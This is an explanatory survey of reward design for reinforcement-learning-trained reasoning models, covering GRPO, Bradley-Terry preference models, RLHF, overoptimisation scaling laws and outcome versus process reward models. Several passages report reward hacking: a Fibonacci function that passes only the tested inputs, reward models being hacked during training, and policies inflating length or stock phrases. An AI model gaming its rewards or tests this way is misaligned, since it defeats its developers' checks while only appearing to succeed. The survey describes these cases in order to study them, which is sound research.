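# Reward Models for Large Reasoning Models: What Research Has Established and Why Reward Design Is Still Called Preliminary

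## What a reward is and how it trains a reasoning model

A large reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before its final answer. The chain of thought is ordinary text that can include calculations, checks, false starts and second attempts. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem several times, some procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes the attempts with high rewards more likely. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were the first models to use this kind of training successfully. Their successors now solve mathematical and programming problems that are very hard even for specialists.

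In its purest form, the method needs no written examples of good reasoning for the model to copy. The reward alone determines which attempts count as good. Yet in 2025 researchers still described reward design as preliminary. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists it among the open challenges. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, call the relationship between rewards and problems such as hallucination "poorly understood". Models therefore learn to do very hard reasoning from rewards whose design is, by these accounts, immature. Whether that is a contradiction depends on what a reward has to do during training and on what "preliminary" means.

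### Reward functions, reward models and verifiers

The language model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, which is the question or task. The response is everything the model writes, both its chain of thought and its final answer.

A reward function is any procedure that turns a response into a number, and it can be very short. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* gives the example of a prompt that asks for the sum of all primes below 20. The model puts its final answer in a box (a typesetting convention from mathematics), and a small program extracts it. The reward is 1 if the answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. For a prompt that asks for a function computing Fibonacci numbers, the program runs the model's code on the inputs 0, 1 and 10 and checks that it returns 0, 1 and 55. It can give the reward only when every test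 passes, or in proportion to the number passed. Both rewards are rule-based because a fixed program computes them.

Suppose the prompt instead asks for an explanation of opportunity cost, another of Lambert's examples. No short program can measure clarity or helpfulness, so the usual substitute is a reward model, a neural network trained to serve as the reward function. Many reward models learn from people's choices between pairs of responses, using a formula called the Bradley-Terry model to convert those choices into scores.

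A verifier is a program or model that judges whether a response is correct, such as a set of unit tests or a language model that compares an answer with a reference solution. The terms overlap because a verifier's verdict is a reward when it is written as a number and used in training, and a verifier that is a trained network is also a reward model. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) treat the source of the standard of judgement as more important than these overlaps in terminology. With a rule-based reward, each task comes with its own answer or test suite. A reward model learned from human judgements is a reusable evaluator that contains the standard and applies it to responses no person has looked at.

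Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check. Lambert, who worked on the paper that coined the term, recounts that the name nearly included "ground truth". That phrase fits arithmetic, where there is one right answer, but not programming, where a test can accept many different solutions. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLVR as the dominant way to train large reasoning models after their initial training on text.

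### A response as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning has its own mathematical language, that of the Markov decision process: an agent finds itself in a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Pan and colleagues fit the language model into it as follows. The state is the prompt together with the text so far. The action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The new state is simply the old text with that token added, so nothing in the transition is random. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the response, then at step t

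state: sₜ = (x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)  action: aₜ = yₜ

and training looks for the policy π that makes the expected total reward as large as possible:

J(π) = E[ r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_H, a_H) ]

Here H is the maximum length of a response, r is the reward function, and E is the average over prompts and the policy's random token choices.

This sum includes a reward for every token. Most training gives rewards less often, but the sum still applies because a token's reward can be zero. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens and five steps. An outcome reward is zero for the first 999 tokens and gives one number for the whole response at the last token, so the sum reduces to that number. A step reward gives five numbers, one at the end of each step. A token reward gives a number at each of the 1,000 tokens. Reward models differ in the same way. An outcome reward model scores a whole solution by how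 likely its final answer is to be right, while a process reward model scores each step.

An outcome reward is the easiest to obtain and the least informative. It doesn't show which of the response's 1,000 tokens deserved the credit, which is called the credit assignment problem. The problem is harder when the model works as an agent, calling tools and reading the results over many turns, because success or failure at the end may depend on a decision made many turns earlier. In this setting, Yang and colleagues treat a whole turn as one action and note that the agent usually sees only part of its environment's state.

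Under this formulation, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible responses of 1,000 tokens, but a reward model is trained on scores for only a few hundred thousand, or perhaps a few million. Pan and colleagues identify two consequences. As training changes the policy, its responses move away from those the reward model was trained on, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Its scores can also shift noticeably when only the surface of a response changes, because even a slight rewording is formally a different state, and one that is probably not in its training data.

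### From scores to updates

A reward is a number that an optimiser uses to change the policy. Lambert summarises the cycle as sampling several answers to several questions, adjusting the model towards the correct ones, and repeating. The adjustment raises or lowers the probability of each token in proportion to the advantage, which measures how much better a response did than some baseline. Without a baseline, a reward of 1 would count as much on a problem the policy always solves as on one it almost never solves.

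Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard method, trains a separate network to predict the baseline. That network is typically about as large as the policy, which makes it expensive in memory and computation. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without it. For each prompt it samples a group of G responses, scores them, and uses the group's own average as the baseline:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

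where rᵢ is the reward of response i and std is the standard deviation, the typical distance of the rewards from their mean.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used groups of 16. Suppose that 4 of the 16 responses are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the other 12 receive 0. The mean is 4/16 = 0.25. The variance is (4 × 0.75² + 12 × 0.25²)/16 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. Each correct response therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The four positive advantages and the twelve negative ones cancel exactly, as they always must. Other splits of the same group give other weights:

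| Correct responses out of 16 | Advantage of a correct one | Advantage of a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success and strongly discourages a rare failure. Every token in a response shares the response's advantage, so if a correct solution contains a mistake that the model later fixed, training reinforces the mistake along with the fix. Averaging over many groups offsets this problem because steps that lower the chance of success appear more often in wrong responses than in right ones.

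Dividing by the standard deviation preserves only the relative spacing of the rewards within a group. If four responses score 0.51 and twelve score 0.50, the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58. This hardly matters for a rule that gives only 1 or 0, but it matters a good deal for a reward model. A difference of 0.01 between equally good responses may be noise, and the formula gives it the same weight in training as a difference between 0 and 1.

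If all 16 responses are correct, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, the standard deviation is zero, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. In practice the advantages are zero, and the group provides no training signal about the task. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls the probability of this the silent-group rate. If each response is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the rate is p^G + (1 − p)^G, where G is the group size. With G = 16, the rate is only 1% at p = 0.25, but 44% at p = 0.95 and 85% at p = 0.01. Groups of 64 would cut those last two figures to about 4% and 53%, but would require four times as many sampled responses. No group size helps with a problem that the policy always solves or never solves.

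This problem gets worse as the policy improves. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced a modified version of GRPO, found that the number of prompts with only correct responses kept rising during training, so fewer prompts in each batch had any effect. It therefore discards groups whose responses are all correct or all incorrect, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups that contain both. With this change, training reached the same performance sooner, though *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that generating the discarded responses still takes computation. Even a perfectly accurate reward can thus be useless on a problem that is too easy or too hard for the policy at that moment.

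### Limits on drift, and the other use of a reward

GRPO restrains the policy in two ways. Within a single update, a clipping rule removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set ratio. Across updates, the objective subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model from which training started. The penalty is a coefficient β times an estimate of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For one token, with ρ the reference model's probability for it divided by the current policy's, the estimate is

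D = ρ − ln ρ − 1

D is zero when the reference model and the policy give a token the same probability, and positive otherwise. If the reference model gave the token a probability of 0.2 and the policy now gives it 0.4, then ρ = 0.5 and D = 0.19.

The penalty keeps the policy's language readable and keeps its responses in the region where a learned reward is more likely to be accurate. It is less clear how much of this penalty reasoning models need. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model described in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek set β at 0.001, which makes the penalty tiny compared with an advantage of +1.73. It also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps in a run of 10,400 steps. This slows the policy's drift without tying it to its starting point. Many later recipes drop the penalty, on the grounds that a model must be free to move far from its starting point to discover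 new ways of reasoning.

Rewards can also improve a model's answers after training, without changing the policy. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n responses to a prompt, a reward model or verifier scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists guiding a model during use as one of three main roles for reward models, along with reinforcement learning and selecting training data. If a policy again solves a problem a quarter of the time, the probability that at least one of 16 independent attempts is correct is 99%. A perfect scorer would therefore raise the success rate from 25% to 99%, while choosing at random would leave it at 25%. The scorer can't be a rule that checks responses against a known answer, because a user with a real question doesn't have that answer.

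A scorer's mistakes also do less harm in best-of-n than in training. In best-of-n they can spoil the choice among n responses, but in training the policy learns from them, which can lead to reward hacking, where a model gets a high reward through behaviour the designers did not intend. For example, a function that returned 0, 1 and 55 for the three inputs in Lambert's Fibonacci tests, and nonsense for every other number, would earn the full reward. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had seen them hacked in large-scale training.

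### Three tests of a mature reward

Calling reward design "preliminary" is vague without a standard for what counts as mature. Three tests would distinguish a mature method from an immature one.

Researchers can measure a reward model's accuracy by checking it against responses of known quality and counting how often it is right. In a mature field, higher accuracy would reliably mean a better policy at the end of training. GRPO gives some reason to doubt that it does, because the algorithm uses only comparisons between responses to the same prompt. A reward model could be good at telling strong responses from weak ones across a whole test set and still rank the responses within each group wrongly. Pan and colleagues raise the more practical problem that the outcome of a training run also depends on the algorithm, the data and the way responses are sampled. This makes it hard to attribute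 an improvement to the reward, and harder still to reproduce it.

The score should also stay meaningful under heavy optimisation. Overoptimisation is training past the point where a rising score still means better responses, and it is a serious risk at the scale of modern training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run used 512 responses at each of its 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million responses. In a run of that size, a flaw in the reward that only one response in 100,000 exploits would be exploited about fifty times even if the policy never changed. Training also makes the exploit more common each time it is rewarded, because a lone success in a group of 16 has an advantage of +3.87, whether or not the success is genuine.

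Finally, the method should work on tasks without a known answer. Yang and colleagues point to creative writing, open-ended questions and long agent tasks, where several outcomes may be acceptable and their quality depends on context or on distant consequences. A program that checks for 77 in a box can't score such tasks, and a learned score is only a proxy for what the designers wanted. Human judges are a poor alternative because reading ever longer chains of thought is slow and costly, and on problems at or beyond expert level they may need a model's help to find the errors.

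## 2017–2023: rewards learned from human comparisons

The first reward models for modern reinforcement learning scored behaviour that people can recognise but not specify. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good backflip in terms of a simulated robot's joints, but anyone can watch two short clips and say which looks more like a backflip. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a reward model on about 900 such choices, made in under an hour. Using this model, the robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time.

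### Why people compare instead of scoring

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons mainly because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. Comparisons were also quick, with contractors needing three to five seconds for a typical pair of one- to two-second clips.

Comparisons could also be easier for a network to learn from. In one test, a program either gave the true total reward of each clip or picked the better of two clips. On the robotics tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari video games, where the researchers had clipped the rewards to a common size, neither method was consistently better. Human consistency is therefore a stronger reason to use comparisons than any general advantage in training.

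With 700 human comparisons, the learned reward worked nearly as well as the real one on the robotics tasks. It did much worse when the comparisons all came from the start of training. In Pong, a tennis-like game, the reward model sometimes learned only part of the goal from these early clips. The policy then learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless identical rallies.

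OpenAI then applied the method to language. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used it to train models to summarize Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended it to general requests and produced InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

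InstructGPT's training began with supervised learning on about 13,000 prompts, so that the model could already follow instructions passably. The model then wrote several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a contractor ranked four to nine of them at a time, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs per ranking. A 6-billion-parameter reward model learned to predict the preferred response in each pair. Finally, PPO trained the policy to raise the reward model's score on 31,000 prompts, with a KL penalty for drifting from the supervised model. Contractors preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

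### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, turns choices into scores. Suppose that each response has a positive strength and wins comparisons in proportion to it, so that a response of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 three times in four. Writing the strength as exp(r) lets the score r be any number, positive or negative. The probability that people prefer response A to response B is then

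P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by exp(r_A) gives the second, which depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance that A is preferred. For a gap of 1.1, exp(−1.1) is 0.333, and 1/1.333 is 75%. A gap of 2.2 gives 90%. In the same way, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

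To fit the scores, training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected)

With a gap of 1.1, the loss is 0.29 if the annotator chooses A and 1.39 if the annotator chooses B. If 75 out of 100 annotators choose A, the average loss is lowest when the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10, the gap at which the predicted share for A is also 75%. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right choice.

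The gap therefore measures how reliably people choose A, not how much better A is. A misspelling that everyone notices can produce a wider gap than a serious factual error that half the annotators miss.

A score also has no natural zero. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the gaps between scores, so it doesn't change the loss. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. The arbitrary offset is harmless in training, since GRPO, for example, subtracts the group's average anyway. But it means that a high score doesn't show that a response is good, because the best of several bad responses also wins its comparisons.

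The scores reflect the preferences of particular people. For InstructGPT, these were about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, who followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. They agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. A separate group, whose judgements were not used in the training data, agreed among themselves 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time.

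Ouyang and colleagues also split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors they had learned from and 69.6% of those made by the excluded group. A reward model predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would have. The small drop suggests that the contractors largely shared the same taste, at least among people hired through the same channels.

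The policy also learned the contractors' habits. The contractors had instructions to reward "epistemic humility", and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is why InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the result could not be predicted accurately.

### AI annotators

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers soon tried having a language model compare responses instead. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic did this for judgements of harmlessness. They wrote 16 principles, such as choosing what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say. For each pair of responses, they gave a model one randomly drawn principle and a multiple-choice question about which response was better. The model's probabilities for the two options became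 the label, so a label could be 70/30 instead of all or nothing. They trained the reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared human and AI labels directly. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) They trained policies on each kind and asked people to judge the results against a supervised baseline:

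| Task and measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the baseline | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the baseline | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: responses judged harmless (baseline 64%) | 76% | 88% |

The differences on the first two tasks were not statistically significant, and Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. However, the order in which the two responses appeared could change which one the AI annotator preferred, especially with smaller models, so the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

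*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes AI labels as proxies for human ones and raises the question of how far their bias carries into the trained policy. A reward model trained on AI labels imitates a language model's judgments, which are themselves imitations of human preferences.

### The reward inside the policy

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without a separate reward model. RLHF maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, π_ref. For any reward r, the policy that does this best has a known form:

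π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

Calculating Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response, which is hopeless. But Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between their scores, so it cancels. The remaining term, β ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], is the implicit reward. It is high when the policy gives a response a higher probability than the reference model does. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) puts this term into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy on the comparisons directly:

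loss = −ln σ( β ln[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β ln[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

where y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Suppose β is 0.1. To reach a gap of 1.1, and so a 75% chance, the policy must make the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's about 60,000 (e¹¹) times what it was under the reference model. Small changes per token can achieve this, because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the preferred response has 100 tokens and the other response's probability does not change, an average rise of 12% per token is enough.

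On models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO in controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. It is also much simpler to run, because the policy doesn't generate text during training. However, this means the policy learns from a fixed set of comparisons, much as the Pong player did.

### How far a learned reward can be pushed

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen a learned reward fail under heavy optimisation. They trained summarising policies against one reward model, varying the amount of optimisation, and asked people to judge the summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, and eventually people tended to dislike the ones that the reward model scored highest.

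Mapping this effect precisely would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of human judges. The scores of this "gold" model, a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, defined which response was better, and they were used to label 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against a proxy, using PPO or best-of-n selection, and recorded the gold score along the way. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

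They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the policy had moved from where it started:

d = √KL(optimised policy ‖ initial policy)

For best-of-n this needs no experiment, because the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Two formulas fitted the gold score R, measured from the initial policy's average:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

In both, α is the initial benefit of optimising, and β (unrelated to the KL coefficient above) is the rate at which the benefit erodes. The values differ between the two methods and between reward models. For best-of-n, the slope α − 2βd reaches zero at d = α/2β, where the gold score peaks at α²/4β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen purely for illustration, the peak is at d = 2:

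| Responses to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

In this example, picking the best of 22,000 responses is worse than picking the best of 10. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

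Larger reward models did better. In the reinforcement learning runs, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew while α hardly changed, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons made a substantial difference, but training on the same comparisons four times did not help. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at about the same KL divergence.

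In these experiments, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. At any given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also point out that the experiments measure how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from what people want.

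The effect of data remained unclear until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew roughly in proportion to √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost as well, but growth proportional to M or √M clearly did not. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, and the law has not yet been tested with real policy training and human labels.

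Aouad and colleagues note that in 2024 Rafailov's group found the same rise and fall in DPO-style training, even though it uses no explicit reward model.

### Length, stock phrases and the attempted cures

The best-documented flaw in learned rewards is a bias toward longer outputs. Stiennon and colleagues asked annotators to improve summaries with minimal edits, then checked whether other people preferred the edited versions. Across all edits, their larger reward model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate at which people preferred it. When the edit made the summary shorter, the rate fell to 76.4% for people and 62.6% for the reward model.

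Such a bias is mild in the training data and grows under optimisation. If longer answers are usually better among the examples, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will then write answers longer than any in the examples. Gao and colleagues report seeing policies give very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

Stock phrases can spread in the same way. When Bai and colleagues trained for too long against their AI-labelled reward, the policy began adding lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts. They reworded the principles, averaged the labels over all 16 of them, and moved overconfident labels closer to 50/50. They judged informally that the responses became better and more varied.

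Length control mostly shows how much of an apparent improvement is real. After Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length, the share of people who preferred their model's summaries to the human-written ones fell by about 5 points, to roughly 65%, so most of the gain was real. Lee and colleagues found that on one additional dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither human nor AI feedback gave a meaningful improvement after they corrected for length. These adjustments correct the evaluation but do not change the reward. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward does change the training, but someone then has to decide how much quality an extra sentence must add.

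A more general way to handle errors in the reward is to train an ensemble of reward models on the same comparisons and distrust a response when their scores disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tried using the lowest score in the ensemble, and using the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n selection, both methods eliminated overoptimisation, whereas a plain average did not when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With PPO, both methods reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty.

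Running several large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a less demanding design, a single network with three separate output layers, which achieved gold scores similar to those of three full models. Weight averaging reduces compute further by merging the parameters of several reward models into one network, which takes no more compute to run than any one of them. However, merging removes the disagreement between members that the cautious ensembles used as a warning sign.

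None of these methods can detect a mistake that every member shares. If the annotators favoured long answers, every model trained on their choices will score long answers too highly, and the members won't disagree. Aouad and colleagues accept that ensembles and deliberately pessimistic scoring reduce overoptimisation, but their mathematical bound on the achievable gain holds however the reward model is fitted. By their account, a better method can stop a policy from getting worse after its peak, but only more comparisons can raise the limit on the gain. The proof assumes that a comparison carries no information about responses outside it, which is too pessimistic because real reward models do generalise. Even so, the experimental results followed the predicted curve closely.

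### Why this was a poor guide to long reasoning

These reward models learned from text very different from long mathematical solutions. The summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' work were under 48 tokens. Nearly 57% of the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and Ouyang and colleagues' ten prompt categories did not include mathematics. Contractors were also generally told to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge. This makes sense for getting clean labels, but it excludes the problems on which a reasoning model most needs a reliable judge.

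Annotators can also prefer a wrong answer to a correct one. Agreement of 73% is respectable for a question of taste, where people can reasonably differ. But one wrong sign in a 2,000-token proof makes it wrong, however many people like it, and an annotator who reads quickly will probably miss the error.

Gao and colleagues give an example in which a wrong answer receives a higher preference score than the right one. The prompt was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Choosing from 10 responses, the proxy reward model picked "A sponge", which is correct. From 100, it picked a tornado, and from 30,000, a sentence about potholes. Even the gold model, which stood in for human judgement, scored the pothole answer above the sponge (0.55 against 0.48).

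This problem is worse in reinforcement learning because the scores are relative. When every attempt in a group is wrong, a program that checks the answer gives GRPO nothing to learn from, but a preference reward model still ranks the attempts, so training pushes the policy towards whichever wrong solution reads best.

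## 2021–2024: verifiers and scores for each reasoning step

Many math problems have a known final answer, so a reward model can learn to predict whether a solution is right instead of learning what people prefer. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI built such a model for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), and other researchers soon tried scoring each step as well as the whole solution.

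### Predicting whether a solution is right

Cobbe and colleagues tested their verifier on GSM8K, a set of 8,500 math word problems they had commissioned. Each problem takes two to eight steps of simple arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. A 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 trained on the written solutions solved only about a fifth of the test problems. Extrapolating from several model sizes, the researchers estimated that this kind of training would need a model with 10¹⁶ parameters to reach 80%.

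They therefore trained a second model, the verifier, to check the first, the generator. The generator went through the training problems only twice, because longer training made its solutions too alike. It then wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a program marked a solution correct if its final answer matched the known one. The verifier learned to predict these marks. On each test problem, the verifier scored 100 new solutions and the highest-scoring one was chosen, a method called best-of-n selection.

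This verifier is an outcome reward model (ORM). If r is the predicted probability that a solution is right, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the usual loss is

loss = −[ y ln r + (1 − y) ln(1 − r) ]

The loss for a prediction of 0.9 is 0.11 if the solution is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. Cobbe and colleagues used the squared error instead, but found that the choice made almost no difference. Either way, the score estimates the probability that a solution is right, which a Bradley-Terry score does not. About nine in ten solutions that score 0.9 should be right, so when every attempt at a problem is wrong, a good ORM scores them all low.

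With the full training set, the 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that adding the verifier helped about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. The success rate rose until the verifier had about 400 solutions to choose from, but then began to fall. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. Gao's group later measured this overoptimisation in preference models. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which the researchers took as a sign that the verifier might be relying on fairly coarse cues instead of checking the solution thoroughly.

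The training labels are also flawed, because a solution can reach the right answer by wrong steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. A man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model has to work out how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly calculated six masks a day. It then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2, and answered 12. Because 12 is the right answer, the program labels the whole solution correct, including the nonsensical statements.

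### Two comparisons with different results

A process reward model (PRM) avoids this problem if its training labels say which steps are right. For a solution with K steps, the loss is the ORM loss added up over the steps:

loss = −Σᵢ [ yᵢ ln rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − rᵢ) ], for i = 1 to K

where yᵢ says whether step i is correct and rᵢ is the model's prediction. Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, collected these labels by asking annotators to find the first major mistake in a solution. All steps before it counted as correct, and that step and everything after it as incorrect. After cleaning, they had 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

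The researchers had a 70-billion-parameter policy, trained to imitate GSM8K's written solutions, write 96 solutions to each test problem. They then compared three ways of choosing among them. Majority voting takes the most common final answer. The other two methods weight each vote by the solution's score from an outcome reward model (ORM) or a process reward model (PRM).

| Method of choosing | Wrong final answers | Right answers with at least one wrong step |
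|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The ORM and the PRM did almost equally well on final answers. The figures in the last column are noisy. The ORM's figure is 0.6% if both annotators had to report an error and 8.3% if only one did.

The ORM had learned a surprising amount about individual steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on just 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it is easier for a model to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer internally. They caution that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

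The ORM's ability to detect wrong steps also showed in training. The researchers started with a policy that had seen only five worked examples and reinforced every solution with the right final answer. Even when an ORM chose among the trained policy's solutions, 12.4% of those with right answers contained a wrong step. When the researchers instead reinforced the solutions that the ORM scored highest, the figure fell to 5.5%. Training on the ORM's estimate of correctness thus led to fewer solutions with wrong steps than training on an exact check of the final answer.

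In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model and harder problems. The model was GPT-4 before any training on human feedback, and the problems came from MATH, a set of competition problems. Annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases such as a valid but unhelpful step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

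Human labels were expensive, so the researchers repeatedly retrained the PRM and sent annotators the wrong-answer solutions it rated highest. These were informative because the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a smaller simulation, this kind of selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful as random selection did.

To compare whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the PRM's step scores, which gives the estimated probability that every step is right. Ten steps scored 0.98 each give 0.82, but if one of them scores 0.2 instead, the product falls to 0.17. Multiplying also penalises longer solutions. Forty steps scored 0.98 each give 0.45.

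The generator produced 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH test problems. The researchers also used recent exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, with 100 solutions per question.

| Test | Majority vote | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MATH problems | 69.6% | 72.4% | 78.2% |
| 234 recent exam questions | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The PRM's lead on MATH grew with the number of solutions it could choose from. But the two models had been trained on different solutions. The ORM's training set was ten times larger, and the PRM's was full of deliberately chosen hard cases. Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, using the large PRM in place of human annotators. They labelled the same solutions in three ways: step by step with the large PRM, as a whole with the large PRM, and as a whole with the answer check. Step labels produced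 the best reward models at every dataset size. The large PRM's whole-solution labels also clearly beat those from the answer check, which marks solutions as correct even when wrong reasoning leads to the right answer. Some of the ORM's deficit therefore comes from mislabelled solutions, and the rest from labels that don't show where the mistake is.

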